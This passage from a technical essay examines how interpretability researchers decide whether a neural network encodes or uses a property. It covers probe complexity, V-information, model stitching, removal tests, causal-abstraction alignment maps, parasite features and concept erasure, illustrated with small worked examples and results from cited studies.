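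This experiment used the architecture family, meaning new MLPs with the same design as the network's own classifier but without its trained weights. A larger family gave a correlation of 0.482, slightly higher than the matching family's, while a smaller one gave 0.391. The results suggest that the probe should be at least as powerful as the network's own classifier, but they don't show that an exact match is best. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a network encodes a property such as part of speech, because its groupings were arbitrary.

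### Later layers as a test of similarity

Almudévar and Ortega used model stitching to compare 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. In model stitching, a small trained map connects one network's early layers to a second network's trained later layers. They scored each pair by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the second network's usual accuracy. They then repeated this in the opposite direction and took the lower score, because information that one layer has discarded may still be present in the other.

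Apart from the stitcher, the family has the same architecture and weights as the second network's own reader. The stitcher's form determines how much it can contribute. Almudévar and Ortega tried approximate rotations, rotations with rescaling, and unrestricted affine maps. They trained the affine maps to reduce classification error, so these maps could improve the features as well as translate them from one network's format to the other's.

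They also measured similarity without using the later layers, by testing how accurately a linear map could reconstruct each hidden state from the other. Stitching almost always worked when the reconstruction was nearly perfect, but it also often worked when the reconstruction was poor. The second network's later layers need only the information that helps with classification, so two hidden states can be equally useful to them while differing in many other ways.

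Several standard ways of comparing hidden states have a similar limitation. In fully connected networks, two of these measures, CKA and RSA, closely tracked how well one hidden state could be reconstructed from another by rotation and rescaling (R² of 0.937 and 0.912, respectively). Using either measure in effect restricts the comparison to rotations and rescalings, which may bear little relation to what the network's later layers can do.

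The result also depends on the labels. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained on 100 kinds of object and retested them on 20 broader groups, such as one for several kinds of fish. Stitching scores were almost always higher for the broad groups, because two layers can lose different details about individual kinds and still both keep the information that identifies the group. However, they had to train a new linear output layer for this test because the original networks did not output the broad groups.

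## Causal tests and why they also need a limit on complexity

If a linear probe or a copy of the later layers can predict a property from a hidden state, the property is readable from that state. To show that the network uses the property, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. Some researchers think this causal evidence is the evidence that matters.

### The case for testing use

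Networks can make a property readable even when their task does not require it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained models on versions of a task that did not require a grammatical property, such as tense or the number of a sentence's subject. Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from models whose task did require it. The models learned their word vectors from scratch, so they could not have inherited the property from pretrained vectors.

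*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, erasing information about them from the hidden state just before the word-prediction layer should change its predictions. The paper found that high probing accuracy for a property did not mean that BERT used it to predict words.

A removal test also seems to avoid the argument over how powerful a probe should be, because the network's later layers process the altered state with their trained weights and the test measures the network's output. If erasing tense never changed a network's predictions, a probe's 99% accuracy on tense would not help explain them, however simple the probe was.

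One of Hu and colleagues' principles for studying mechanisms is to distinguish readable information from used information. To test whether readable information is used, they recommend removing or changing it and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

### What removal can miss

Erasing a property requires a decision about which observers it should be hidden from. A common method trains a linear probe with weight vector w and subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along w:

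h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

The researcher repeats this until no linear probe can recover the property. A nonlinear probe may still recover it, and the later layers are nonlinear unless only the output layer remains.

In the earlier example of a hidden state made of two coin flips, a and b, no linear readout can extract the exclusive-or, so linear erasure has nothing to remove. The state and the output stay the same, which suggests that the network does not use the exclusive-or, even if the next layer computes it. Hiding the exclusive-or from every possible observer would require destroying a full bit, for example by keeping a and discarding b. If the output then changed, the cause might be the loss of b rather than the loss of the exclusive-or.

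Hu and colleagues also argue that an effect on behaviour does not show what a component does. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down at once. After permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so its effect overstates what the region contributes. In neural networks, the effect of disabling an attention head can understate its contribution, because later components sometimes compensate. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation a component is supposed to perform and derive specific predictions from it.

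### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

In causal abstraction, such predictions come from a complete algorithm, which is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A network implements the algorithm if corresponding changes to the network and the algorithm have the same effect.

Sutter and colleagues use a task with four inputs, in which the network must determine whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄. One algorithm for this task computes two variables, L (whether x₁ = x₂) and R (whether x₃ = x₄), and outputs "yes" if they have the same value.

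To test whether the network has a counterpart of L, a researcher chooses two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the first pair matches in the base and the second does not, so the answer is "no". In the source, the first pair does not match. If L takes its value from the source and everything else stays as it was in the base, both variables are false, so the algorithm answers "yes". The researcher then copies the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds L from the source run into the base run. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should also change to "yes".

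In a simple network, L might occupy particular neurons. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build such a network by hand for inputs that are single numbers. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they hold L. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also have other roles. In one network trained on this task, researchers found no set of neurons that held the variables, but they found the variables after rotating the space of hidden states.

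The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function φ that re-describes a hidden state so that some of its coordinates match a variable of the algorithm. The swap then takes place in the new coordinates:

h′ = φ⁻¹(L's coordinates from φ(h_source), all other coordinates from φ(h_base)).

The later layers run on h′ as usual. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of test cases in which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search, the standard way to find φ, freezes the network and trains φ to increase this agreement.

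Alignment maps are usually rotations or other linear functions, but the definition of causal abstraction requires only that φ be invertible.

### Why unrestricted maps make the test empty

Sutter and colleagues prove that, without a limit on φ, the test can't distinguish between algorithms. For any algorithm that solves a task, some alignment map lets a network pass every such swap test perfectly, provided that:

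1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs never produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. From every layer, each possible output is within reach: some hidden state makes the later layers rank it strictly first.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
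5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is injectivity, which Sutter and colleagues prove for transformers with randomly drawn weights. The third can fail in language models because the output layer may be unable to rank some words in a large vocabulary first, whatever its input, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Inputs can produce only countably many hidden states, while the real numbers are uncountable, so φ can give each state a different number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state and therefore the input. Swapping a coordinate between two different inputs creates a combination that no input produces. The swapped number identifies the source input, and the other numbers identify the base input. Those two inputs determine what the algorithm would output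 after the swap, so the inverse map can send the combination to a hidden state from which the later layers produce that output. Uncountably many such states exist, so an unused one is always available.

The two-bit state gives a small example. Suppose the later layers output 1 if the first number is above one half, so they simply report a. Consider an algorithm that gets to a by a detour. It computes v = a XOR b and then outputs v XOR b, which equals a. Let the alignment map be

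φ(a, b) = (a XOR b, b),

which exchanges the states (0, 1) and (1, 1) and leaves the other two alone. Copying v from a source input and mapping back gives a state whose first number is v_source XOR b_base. The later layers report that number, which is exactly what the algorithm predicts. The accuracy is 100% over all 16 pairs of base and source, although the later layers never compute an exclusive-or. The map and its inverse do that.

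A linear map could not score 100% here, because the output after the swap would depend on whether a weighted sum of the bits passed a threshold, and no such rule can compute an exclusive-or.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. Their nonlinear maps were reversible residual networks, which are easy to invert.

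They first trained a small network with three layers of 16 units on the equality task. With linear maps, the accuracy for the algorithm with L and R fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were easier to find. On a network with random weights, the most complex map scored above 80%, where guessing gives about 50%.

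The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout their training. Of the four model sizes, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect before the language models had any training. The untrained models do not solve the task, as the theorem requires, so the problem also occurs where the theorem does not apply.

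The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored near 100% at every checkpoint, including the first, while linear maps improved roughly in step with the model. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify taking this as support for linear maps, though they find it tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

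Another experiment, by Sutter and colleagues, is especially informative because the right answer was known. The task had three conditions, p, q and r, each true if a pair of inputs matches. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "p or r", then checks whether both that result and q are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer as each other. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate variables in its second layer and another to hold the second algorithm's, then tested both algorithms on each network. The table gives approximate interchange accuracies at that layer.

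| Variables the network learned to hold | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | The same | 100% | 100% |
| "p and q", "q and r" | The other | 75% | Almost 100% |
| "p or r", q | The same | 100% | 100% |
| "p or r", q | The other | 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while nonlinear maps fit both algorithms in both networks. The test inputs were new, so memorization of the training examples alone does not explain the nonlinear maps' fit.

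Harder tests of generalization can expose some false alignments. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

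One algorithm for the equality task copies x₁ and then computes the answer in a single step. Nonlinear maps also failed on this algorithm, where accuracy stayed at about 50%. The maps probably had too little capacity, since they fitted 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million. No two inputs in a sample of 1.28 million gave the small network identical hidden states, so the information about x₁ was apparently there. The test result for an algorithm can therefore depend on the size of the map.

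### The later layers were already the reader

After each swap in these experiments, the network's trained later layers read the new hidden state and produced the output. Nobody trained a readout, so the reader was more restricted than the frozen family, which allows a trained linear readout at the end. The test was still uninformative because the trainable map came before the reader. If that map is unrestricted, it can compute the algorithm's answer itself and then produce a hidden state that makes the later layers output it.

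Limiting the reader therefore does not limit the map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that this complexity trades off against interchange accuracy, just as a probe's complexity trades off against its accuracy.

The later layers could also supply a limit for the map if one allowed only maps that an architecture like theirs could compute. The limit would have to apply to the inverse as well, because the inverse writes the altered state and can be much harder to compute than the map.

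This limit would block the proof in its present form. The first half would still hold, since a random rotation is enough to give countably many states different numbers in every coordinate, at least with exact arithmetic. The second half needs an arbitrary table that assigns a hidden state to every combination of base and source. A ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of linear pieces, so it can't represent every such table over infinitely many inputs. The proof's conclusion could still be true under the new limit, however. Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers only unrestricted maps, so it remains a conjecture that this limit would make the test informative.

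The limit may be too loose. In the two-bit example, it would exclude the misleading map if only a threshold followed the hidden state, but it would allow the map if a ReLU layer with three units followed, because such a layer can compute (a XOR b, b) for all four states. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map with a hidden size of 64 could align the untrained network at its middle layer, with about a dozen transformer layers remaining. Those layers could probably compute something at least as complicated as the map. The limit would be loosest at early layers, where the most computation remains.

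Using the later layers' trained weights to define the allowed maps would be much stricter, perhaps too strict. A trained layer is a single function and may not be invertible, so this might leave almost no maps to choose from.

### Linear maps that join unrelated pathways

Limiting the map's complexity would not be enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can produce convincing evidence for a variable that the network does not use.

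Their thought experiment begins with a language model that matches verbs to subjects in number, using "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the rest of the model. The model does not choose verbs by gender, but an alignment map can make it seem to follow an absurd algorithm that uses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

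Let g be the value of the extra neuron, and let n be the model's position along a direction that controls the verb, which is plural when n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. The linear map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

is invertible. Take "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, copy the first coordinate from the source, and map back. The second coordinate is still −1 − (−1) = 0 and g is now +1, so n becomes +1 and the model switches to "are". The swap reads gender from a place that the model ignores and writes it to a place that the model uses.

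Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines one direction that separates the inputs with another that steers the output, though the two have no causal relation in the model. They prove that an invertible linear map can join two such directions whenever the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

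Maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation were enough to find parasite features in real models. Each map rotated the hidden state and then applied an invertible linear function to just two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the gender of the subject control the number of the verb.

The second case is more worrying because the algorithm was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it uses a variable for whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps produced the predicted changes.

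Further tests suggested that the model did not rely on what the map had found. Removing the two-dimensional plane the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the plane may have mattered slightly, and later layers might have compensated for its loss. Stronger evidence was that maps of this kind could use the same information about carrying to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible carrying procedure would do.

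A limit based on what the later layers could compute would not exclude these maps, since a rotation and a two-by-two matrix are simpler than almost anything a transformer layer does. A limit based on the trained weights is more useful. In the thought experiment, changing the gender neuron alone does not affect the output, and an observer made of the trained later layers could not read that neuron. Researchers can run the same check on a real model by moving the hidden state only along the direction that separates the inputs. If this doesn't affect how the model chooses its output, the variable is suspect. The variable can still be suspect if there is an effect, because two directions can interact and still serve unrelated purposes, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

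### Implementation, representation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem but draw a different conclusion. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that naive definitions of computation make it trivially easy for a physical system to implement a computation. For Geiger and colleagues, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps. They are inclined to accept even an unrestricted class, because the map gives real control over the network's output. But they add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little.

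They also give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for the task, and the part must be capable of getting it wrong. The third condition is hard to meet if any algorithm that fits the network perfectly is acceptable. Suppose a network treats one pair of different shapes as the same and gives a wrong answer. We could say that it misrepresents the pair, or we could choose a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake, which the network then follows without error. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer an algorithm that fits the network slightly less well.

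Geiger and colleagues justify such preferences by appeal to prediction. If a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation, and does so by first comparing the items within each pair, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map helps make such predictions when the variables it finds are native to how the system works. The results with new names fit this view, since the untrained Pythia model failed that test and the trained one passed.

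This approach does not always favour linear maps. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do encode variables this way. Those networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, stored each symbol as a vector's direction and its position in the sequence as the vector's size. A linear map can't separate the two. The right limit on complexity may therefore differ between systems and tasks.

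Testing a map on new sentences might not expose a parasite feature, though. If one direction separates masculine from feminine nouns in general and another steers verbs in general, a map that joins the two directions should also work on new sentences.

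## Does this settle how complex a probe may be?

If a probe stands in for a particular reader, how complex it may be depends on whose access we are measuring, because the probe should match that reader's abilities. In the two-bit example, the linear probe's 0 bits and the ReLU probe's 1 bit are both correct because the probes stand in for different readers.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) had already argued in *Probing artificial neural networks* that research goals should determine how expressive a probe is. A year later, Pimentel and colleagues explicitly asked what information a component of the network could extract. On this view, the earlier positions on probe complexity are mostly answers to different questions.

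| Position | Reader | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio | Linear readouts | Is the property linearly separable at this layer? |
| Hewitt and Liang | Probes that are poor at memorizing random labels | Is the property easier to learn than an arbitrary list of words? |
| Pimentel and colleagues in 2020 | The most accurate probe available | Is the information there at all? |
| Voita and Titov | A learner who pays for every bit | How much does it take to learn the property from this state? |
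| Pimentel and colleagues in 2022 | Anything one component's architecture can compute | What could this component extract? |
| Frozen family | The trained later layers and a linear readout | What do the trained layers leave readable? |
| *Amnesic Probing* | The network itself, after removal of the property | Does the output depend on the property? |

None of these questions requires hidden states to contain information the input lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how language models represent what is still to come, describes the aim as finding out how existing information becomes represented, organized and potentially used.

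The table doesn't settle which of these questions "encodes" refers to. Spiridonov and colleagues noted that researchers still disagreed about this in October 2026.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tries to derive the probe family without choosing a reader. If two networks end in linear readouts and give identical output scores for every input, then under mild conditions an invertible affine map turns one network's final hidden states into the other's. The paper therefore requires probe families to stay the same under such maps. It proves that if the family's scores must also form a finite-dimensional space, the only families left are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

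The theorem doesn't specify the degree, so it leaves open how complex a probe may be. The exclusive-or of two bits is a + b − 2ab, which has degree 2. A quadratic probe can therefore recover the full bit from the two-bit state, even if the network has only a linear readout left and can't recover any of it. For a hidden state with 768 numbers, a linear score has 769 coefficients and a full quadratic has 296,065. The choice of degree matters in practice, since a compact quadratic probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUC on a task about agreement between words in Pythia models.

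### Could read or does read

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* gives an example of two systems that store the same information but behave differently. A hidden bit θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the right answer to an input bit x is x XOR θ. One solved example reveals θ, which both systems store in memory as p. System A answers x XOR p and is always right, while system B ignores its memory, answers x, and is wrong half the time. In the paper's calculation, both memories have 1 bit of V-information about θ for any family that can read a single bit.

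The architecture family doesn't distinguish the systems either if their last steps have the same design, because B's last step could have had A's weights. The frozen family does distinguish them. If the label is the right answer and the family ends at the system's output, A's output carries 1 bit about the label and B's carries none, since x alone is independent of x XOR θ.

But the frozen family still doesn't test whether a system uses the information. It would find θ in the final hidden state of a system C that copies p there but still answers x. To show that C doesn't use p, a researcher has to flip p and check whether the answer changes. A's answer changes every time, while B's and C's never do.

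For some purposes, Baker and colleagues would allow us to say that B encodes θ. They think the notions of information, usability and use serve different research projects, and they deny that the stricter notions are more correct. Yetman also requires the information to bear on what its user does. A map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone using it to find a street, because nothing that person does has to do with ink. Likewise, B's memory carries information about θ but doesn't represent it for B, because nothing B does has to do with θ.

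Explaining a network's answers requires the stricter standard, but experiments often can't apply it cleanly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* probed BAGEL, another model trained on images and text, and got at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer. At the layer that mattered most, a probe restricted to a single direction got 72.9%, well above chance. But removing that direction, or a larger subspace, had no effect specific to spatial problems. In Chameleon-7B, where the probes were just as accurate, an intervention on a single direction worked.

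The paper interprets this result to mean that the information is entangled with BAGEL's general capacity, so nobody can remove it without disturbing other things. If so, removal can't settle whether BAGEL uses the information. Replacing one value with another, as in flipping p, would be a better test, but it requires knowing where the value is and how to write a new one.

### When many layers remain

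The architecture family has a different problem, which is that its score never rises towards the output and so is highest at the input. For a transformer with twelve layers, the family at the word embeddings contains every parser that twelve such layers could implement. By this standard, the embeddings encode a sentence's grammatical tree at least as well as any later hidden state, even though no layer has processed them yet.

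One could accept this, since the later layers could learn to parse from the embeddings, but it doesn't show what this network has learned. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing probes with probes trained on random representations, which would be useful here. If retrained later layers did as well from an untrained network's hidden states as from a trained one's, the family would exclude almost nothing.

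Pimentel and colleagues avoided the problem by copying one attention head, though the result then depends on which component the researcher copies. The frozen family also avoids it, but gives every layer the same score once the endpoint is fixed.

A compromise would be to let the observer change the later layers' weights and count the bits needed to describe the changes. This is an inference from the variational code, not a published result. That code uses KL(β ‖ α) bits to describe the weights, where α is the prior and β is the distribution the observer ends up with. If α is centred on the network's trained weights with standard deviation σ, and β is equally wide, keeping a trained weight adds no bits and moving it by a distance d adds d²/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

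If the trained layer in the two-bit example outputs ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), a linear readout gets no information about the exclusive-or. Changing the units to ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) makes the exclusive-or linearly readable, because their sum is 1 exactly when the bits differ. This change moves two weights from 0 to −1, which takes about 144 bits to describe when σ = 0.1, not counting the readout or the noise in the weights. The change isn't worth making for 100 labels, which take only 100 bits to encode directly, but it is well worth making for 10,000. A layer that had already learned ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) would need no bits for the change in either case.

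This behaves roughly as a measure of encoding should, but it has obvious defects. The answer depends on σ and on the number of labels, and with enough labels the observer gets nearly everything the architecture family gets. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of distance between functions. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes the penalty for the same change to the unit's behaviour a hundred times as large.

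Several similar codes have been published. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* measures a probe's complexity by the number of bits needed to send its parameters. This is at most one bit per weight when the probe only keeps or deletes trained weights.

Another related method uses the online code but starts from a trained model instead of a fresh probe. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. They measure the area between the learning curve and the final model's average test loss, which they call the excess description length.

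Suppose two models both start at a loss of 1 bit per label and drop abruptly to 0.1, one after 20 examples and the other after 500. Their excess description lengths are 18 bits and 450 bits. Their losses match before and after training, but the first model probably needed only a little information from the examples. Donoway and colleagues show that random labels also give an excess description length near zero, because there is nothing to learn from them, so the final loss has to be reported as well.

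Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, estimate the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance when given access to a model's weights. The exact length can't be computed, so they search for short programs and treat the length of each as an upper bound. They tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes performed strongly on some of the tasks. For models that had only been pretrained, reaching the best performance usually took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced this size by several orders of magnitude.

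Both studies adapt a whole model that receives text, so they don't measure what the later layers could do with a particular hidden state. They do suggest that measuring the code length of changes to trained weights is practical. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled program size at which to call an adaptation superficial, and they report the whole trade-off instead. I expect the same problem with a code for later layers. It would give the code length needed to read a property, but someone would still have to decide what length is too long.

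Networks with known contents would be a good test of the method. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold "p and q" and another to hold "p or r". If the code were consistently shorter for the variables a network really held, over a reasonable range of σ and dataset sizes, that would be a strong argument for the method.

### When the reader and an outsider differ

So far, the later layers have mostly been able to read at least as much as an outside probe. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a system can use information that it cannot read. The case is homomorphic encryption, a kind of cipher that lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them.

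A toy version needs only four bits. Encrypt a as a XOR j and b as b XOR k, where j and k are secret. The exclusive-or of the two encrypted bits is

(a XOR b) XOR (j XOR k),

which is a XOR b in encrypted form. A computer can produce it without learning a, b or the answer. Full schemes can do this for any algebraic circuit.

Suppose a network encrypts its input, adds two numbers in encrypted form and decrypts only the final sum. The network uses the carry, because the carry affects the answer, but an outside probe can't read it. The frozen family can recover only what the sum reveals about the carry, because the trained layers never decrypt it. The architecture family may contain a function that does, since the key must be somewhere in the last layers' weights, but a probe trained from scratch would have to break the cipher to find that function.

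This is a counterexample to any definition that makes readability necessary for encoding. A swap test could still succeed without anyone reading the carry. A researcher who knew where the encrypted carry was could copy it from one run into another that used the same key, and the final sum should change accordingly.

I would treat the homomorphic encryption example as a limit on the definition, not as a likely description of a language model. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may partly explain why learned systems tend towards simpler formats. Nothing obvious in ordinary training would also favour encoding a carry in a form that researchers can't read.

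The gap between reader and outsider also appears when someone tries to erase a concept such as gender from a hidden state. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define success by V-information. A state is guarded against a concept, for a family V, if its V-information about the concept is below some small ε. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, extend the definition to other kinds of loss, but guardedness is still specified relative to a family.

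Suppose linear readouts can't recover gender from a hidden state, and a later linear classifier is trained on that state for a different task. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the classifier chooses between two labels, gender can't be recovered from its answers either, at least for a simplified family whose predictions take only two probability values. The guarantee doesn't hold when there are more than two labels.

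The reason is again the exclusive-or. Suppose four clusters of points lie in the four quadrants of a plane, with one gender in the top right and bottom left and the other in the remaining two. No single line separates the genders, so a linear readout gets no information about gender. But a linear classifier with four labels can identify the quadrant, which determines the gender. It can do this because picking the highest of several scores is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear.

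This matters for removal tests because a language model's last layer chooses among thousands of words, so erasing a property linearly just before that layer doesn't guarantee that the chosen word is free of the property. Ravfogel and colleagues name *Amnesic Probing* among the earlier papers that implied this guarantee.

They also tried this on BERT's final hidden states for short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After using a linear method to erase gender, they trained classifiers to output labels that revealed it as well as possible. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender perfectly, but these labels didn't stand for professions. When they trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish between pairs of professions, the predictions revealed far less about gender. So a later layer could extract the information, but one trained for another task didn't necessarily do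 so.

The right family of predictors depends on the purpose of the erasure. If the aim is to stop someone with access to the hidden states from inferring gender, the family should be the predictors that person could use, and it should be a powerful one. If the aim is to keep gender out of the network's answers, the family should be the network's later layers, up to and including the choice of answer. A frozen family that stopped at the last hidden state would miss the leak through the quadrants.

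A reader's success can also mislead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that learned the same task from different visual cues. When researchers stitched them together, one network's later layers still worked with the other's hidden states. If, for example, one network recognized animals by shape and the other by texture, the stitched network would do well as long as the two cues agreed. Its success would show that the state was usable for naming animals, but not which cue the state contained.

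### Readable but small

A property can be easy to read from a hidden state and still account for very little of its variance. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measure a property's contribution with an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden state from a set of properties, the reverse of an ordinary probe. They then leave out one property and see how much more of the state's variance goes unexplained.

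They studied wav2vec2, a speech model, and BERT. For speech, they used about 230,000 short frames of audiobook recordings and described each by its acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and words. Ordinary probes on the basic version of wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Leaving out the speech sounds damaged the reconstruction more than leaving out the speaker, even though the probes were less accurate on speech sounds.

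The contrast was sharper in a copy of the model that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, the full set of properties explained nearly all the variance. Without the speaker, the remaining properties explained almost none of it, while leaving out speech sounds made hardly any difference. Ordinary probes could still recognize speech sounds in those layers with better than baseline accuracy.

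Speech sounds make up a negligible share of the state in those top layers, but I don't think that share can decide whether the layers encode them. Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, one equal to +10 or −10 and the other to +1 or −1. The second makes up about 1% of the variance, yet a linear readout gets a full bit from it. Dividing the first coordinate by ten raises the second's share to half without changing what a linear readout can learn, and adjusting a later layer's weights could cancel the rescaling.

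There is also direct evidence that small components can matter. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one linear and the other highly nonlinear. Both outputs were correct on new data, and both came from a linear classifier on the last hidden state. The linear property explained over 50% of that state's variance and the nonlinear one about 5%, partly because the network had learned the linear property first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the nonlinear one first.

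Comparisons based on variance are then biased towards the easy property. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard one, although it had learned both. Large variance can also have no effect on behaviour, since only two dimensions of that last hidden state could affect the two answers.

The size of a signal can still matter. An unlimited linear readout can amplify a tiny signal, but a real reader may not be able to. Suppose a coordinate is +0.01 or −0.01 and its sign always matches the label. A readout whose weight can't exceed 1 picks the right label every time but never gives it a probability above 50.25%, so the V-information is only 0.007 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues use this kind of gap between accuracy and V-information to argue for a second definition of erasure, based on accuracy.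 The trained later layers are a reader with fixed weights, so for them the size of a signal can matter a great deal. Lampinen and colleagues also accept that the share of variance has real consequences, such as how large a disturbance it takes to change the network's behaviour.

So the share is worth reporting as a separate number. To find out whether the small part affects the network's output, one could shrink or enlarge only that part and run the frozen later layers. The encoding probe can't show this, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't intervene on anything. Its rankings also depend on which properties the researchers included and how many numbers they used to describe each one.

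### Who chooses the label

Every measure in the table needs a property Y, and basing V on the network's later layers doesn't provide one. The researcher has to supply it, for example "noun", "subject" or "speaker".

This is harmless in one sense, because once someone has defined "noun", whether a given reader can predict nouns from a given hidden state is a matter of fact. But different definitions can give different answers. Pimentel and colleagues took their grammatical trees from one scheme, Universal Dependencies, and warned that this choice could affect their results. A linguist using another scheme might get a different number of bits from the same hidden states, without either number being wrong.

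The definition also counts far too much as encoded if Y can be any label. For example, if Y is "the 417th activation is positive", a linear readout predicts it perfectly, so the hidden state encodes it, along with countless other properties that nobody would want to know about. The claim that the network encodes nouns is interesting because we already had a use for the word "noun".

Different labels can also apply to the same inputs. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. One could say it represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. If information is the only requirement, the cell represents all of these. Choosing a better reader doesn't help when the labels agree on every input the reader has been given.

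The network's own output can serve as a label without human input, but it covers only the end of the computation, and most of what interests us happens earlier. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tries another way to avoid human labels. It trains one encoder to compress the hidden states of the text so far and another to compress later hidden states, each with the sole task of reconstructing its input. It then estimates the mutual information between the two compressed codes.

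Part of the motivation is that a probe's error depends on how variable its label is. A probe for a label that is always 0 has zero error, although there is nothing to know about the label. V-information already corrects for this. A stronger motivation is that nobody has to guess in advance what the network keeps track of. But the result is an amount of shared information, and it doesn't show what that information is about. An encoder trained on reconstruction may also mostly encode whatever takes up the most variance, and so tend to miss properties like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' network.

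Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much. Interventions don't remove the problem, since people usually intervene on features that a probe or a similar tool has already found. A strong intervention can also hide a second mechanism and make the first look like the only one. They advise describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for whatever accounts for it. In a small network with two outputs, this would quickly reveal that an explanation was incomplete, but it is much harder to do with a language model.

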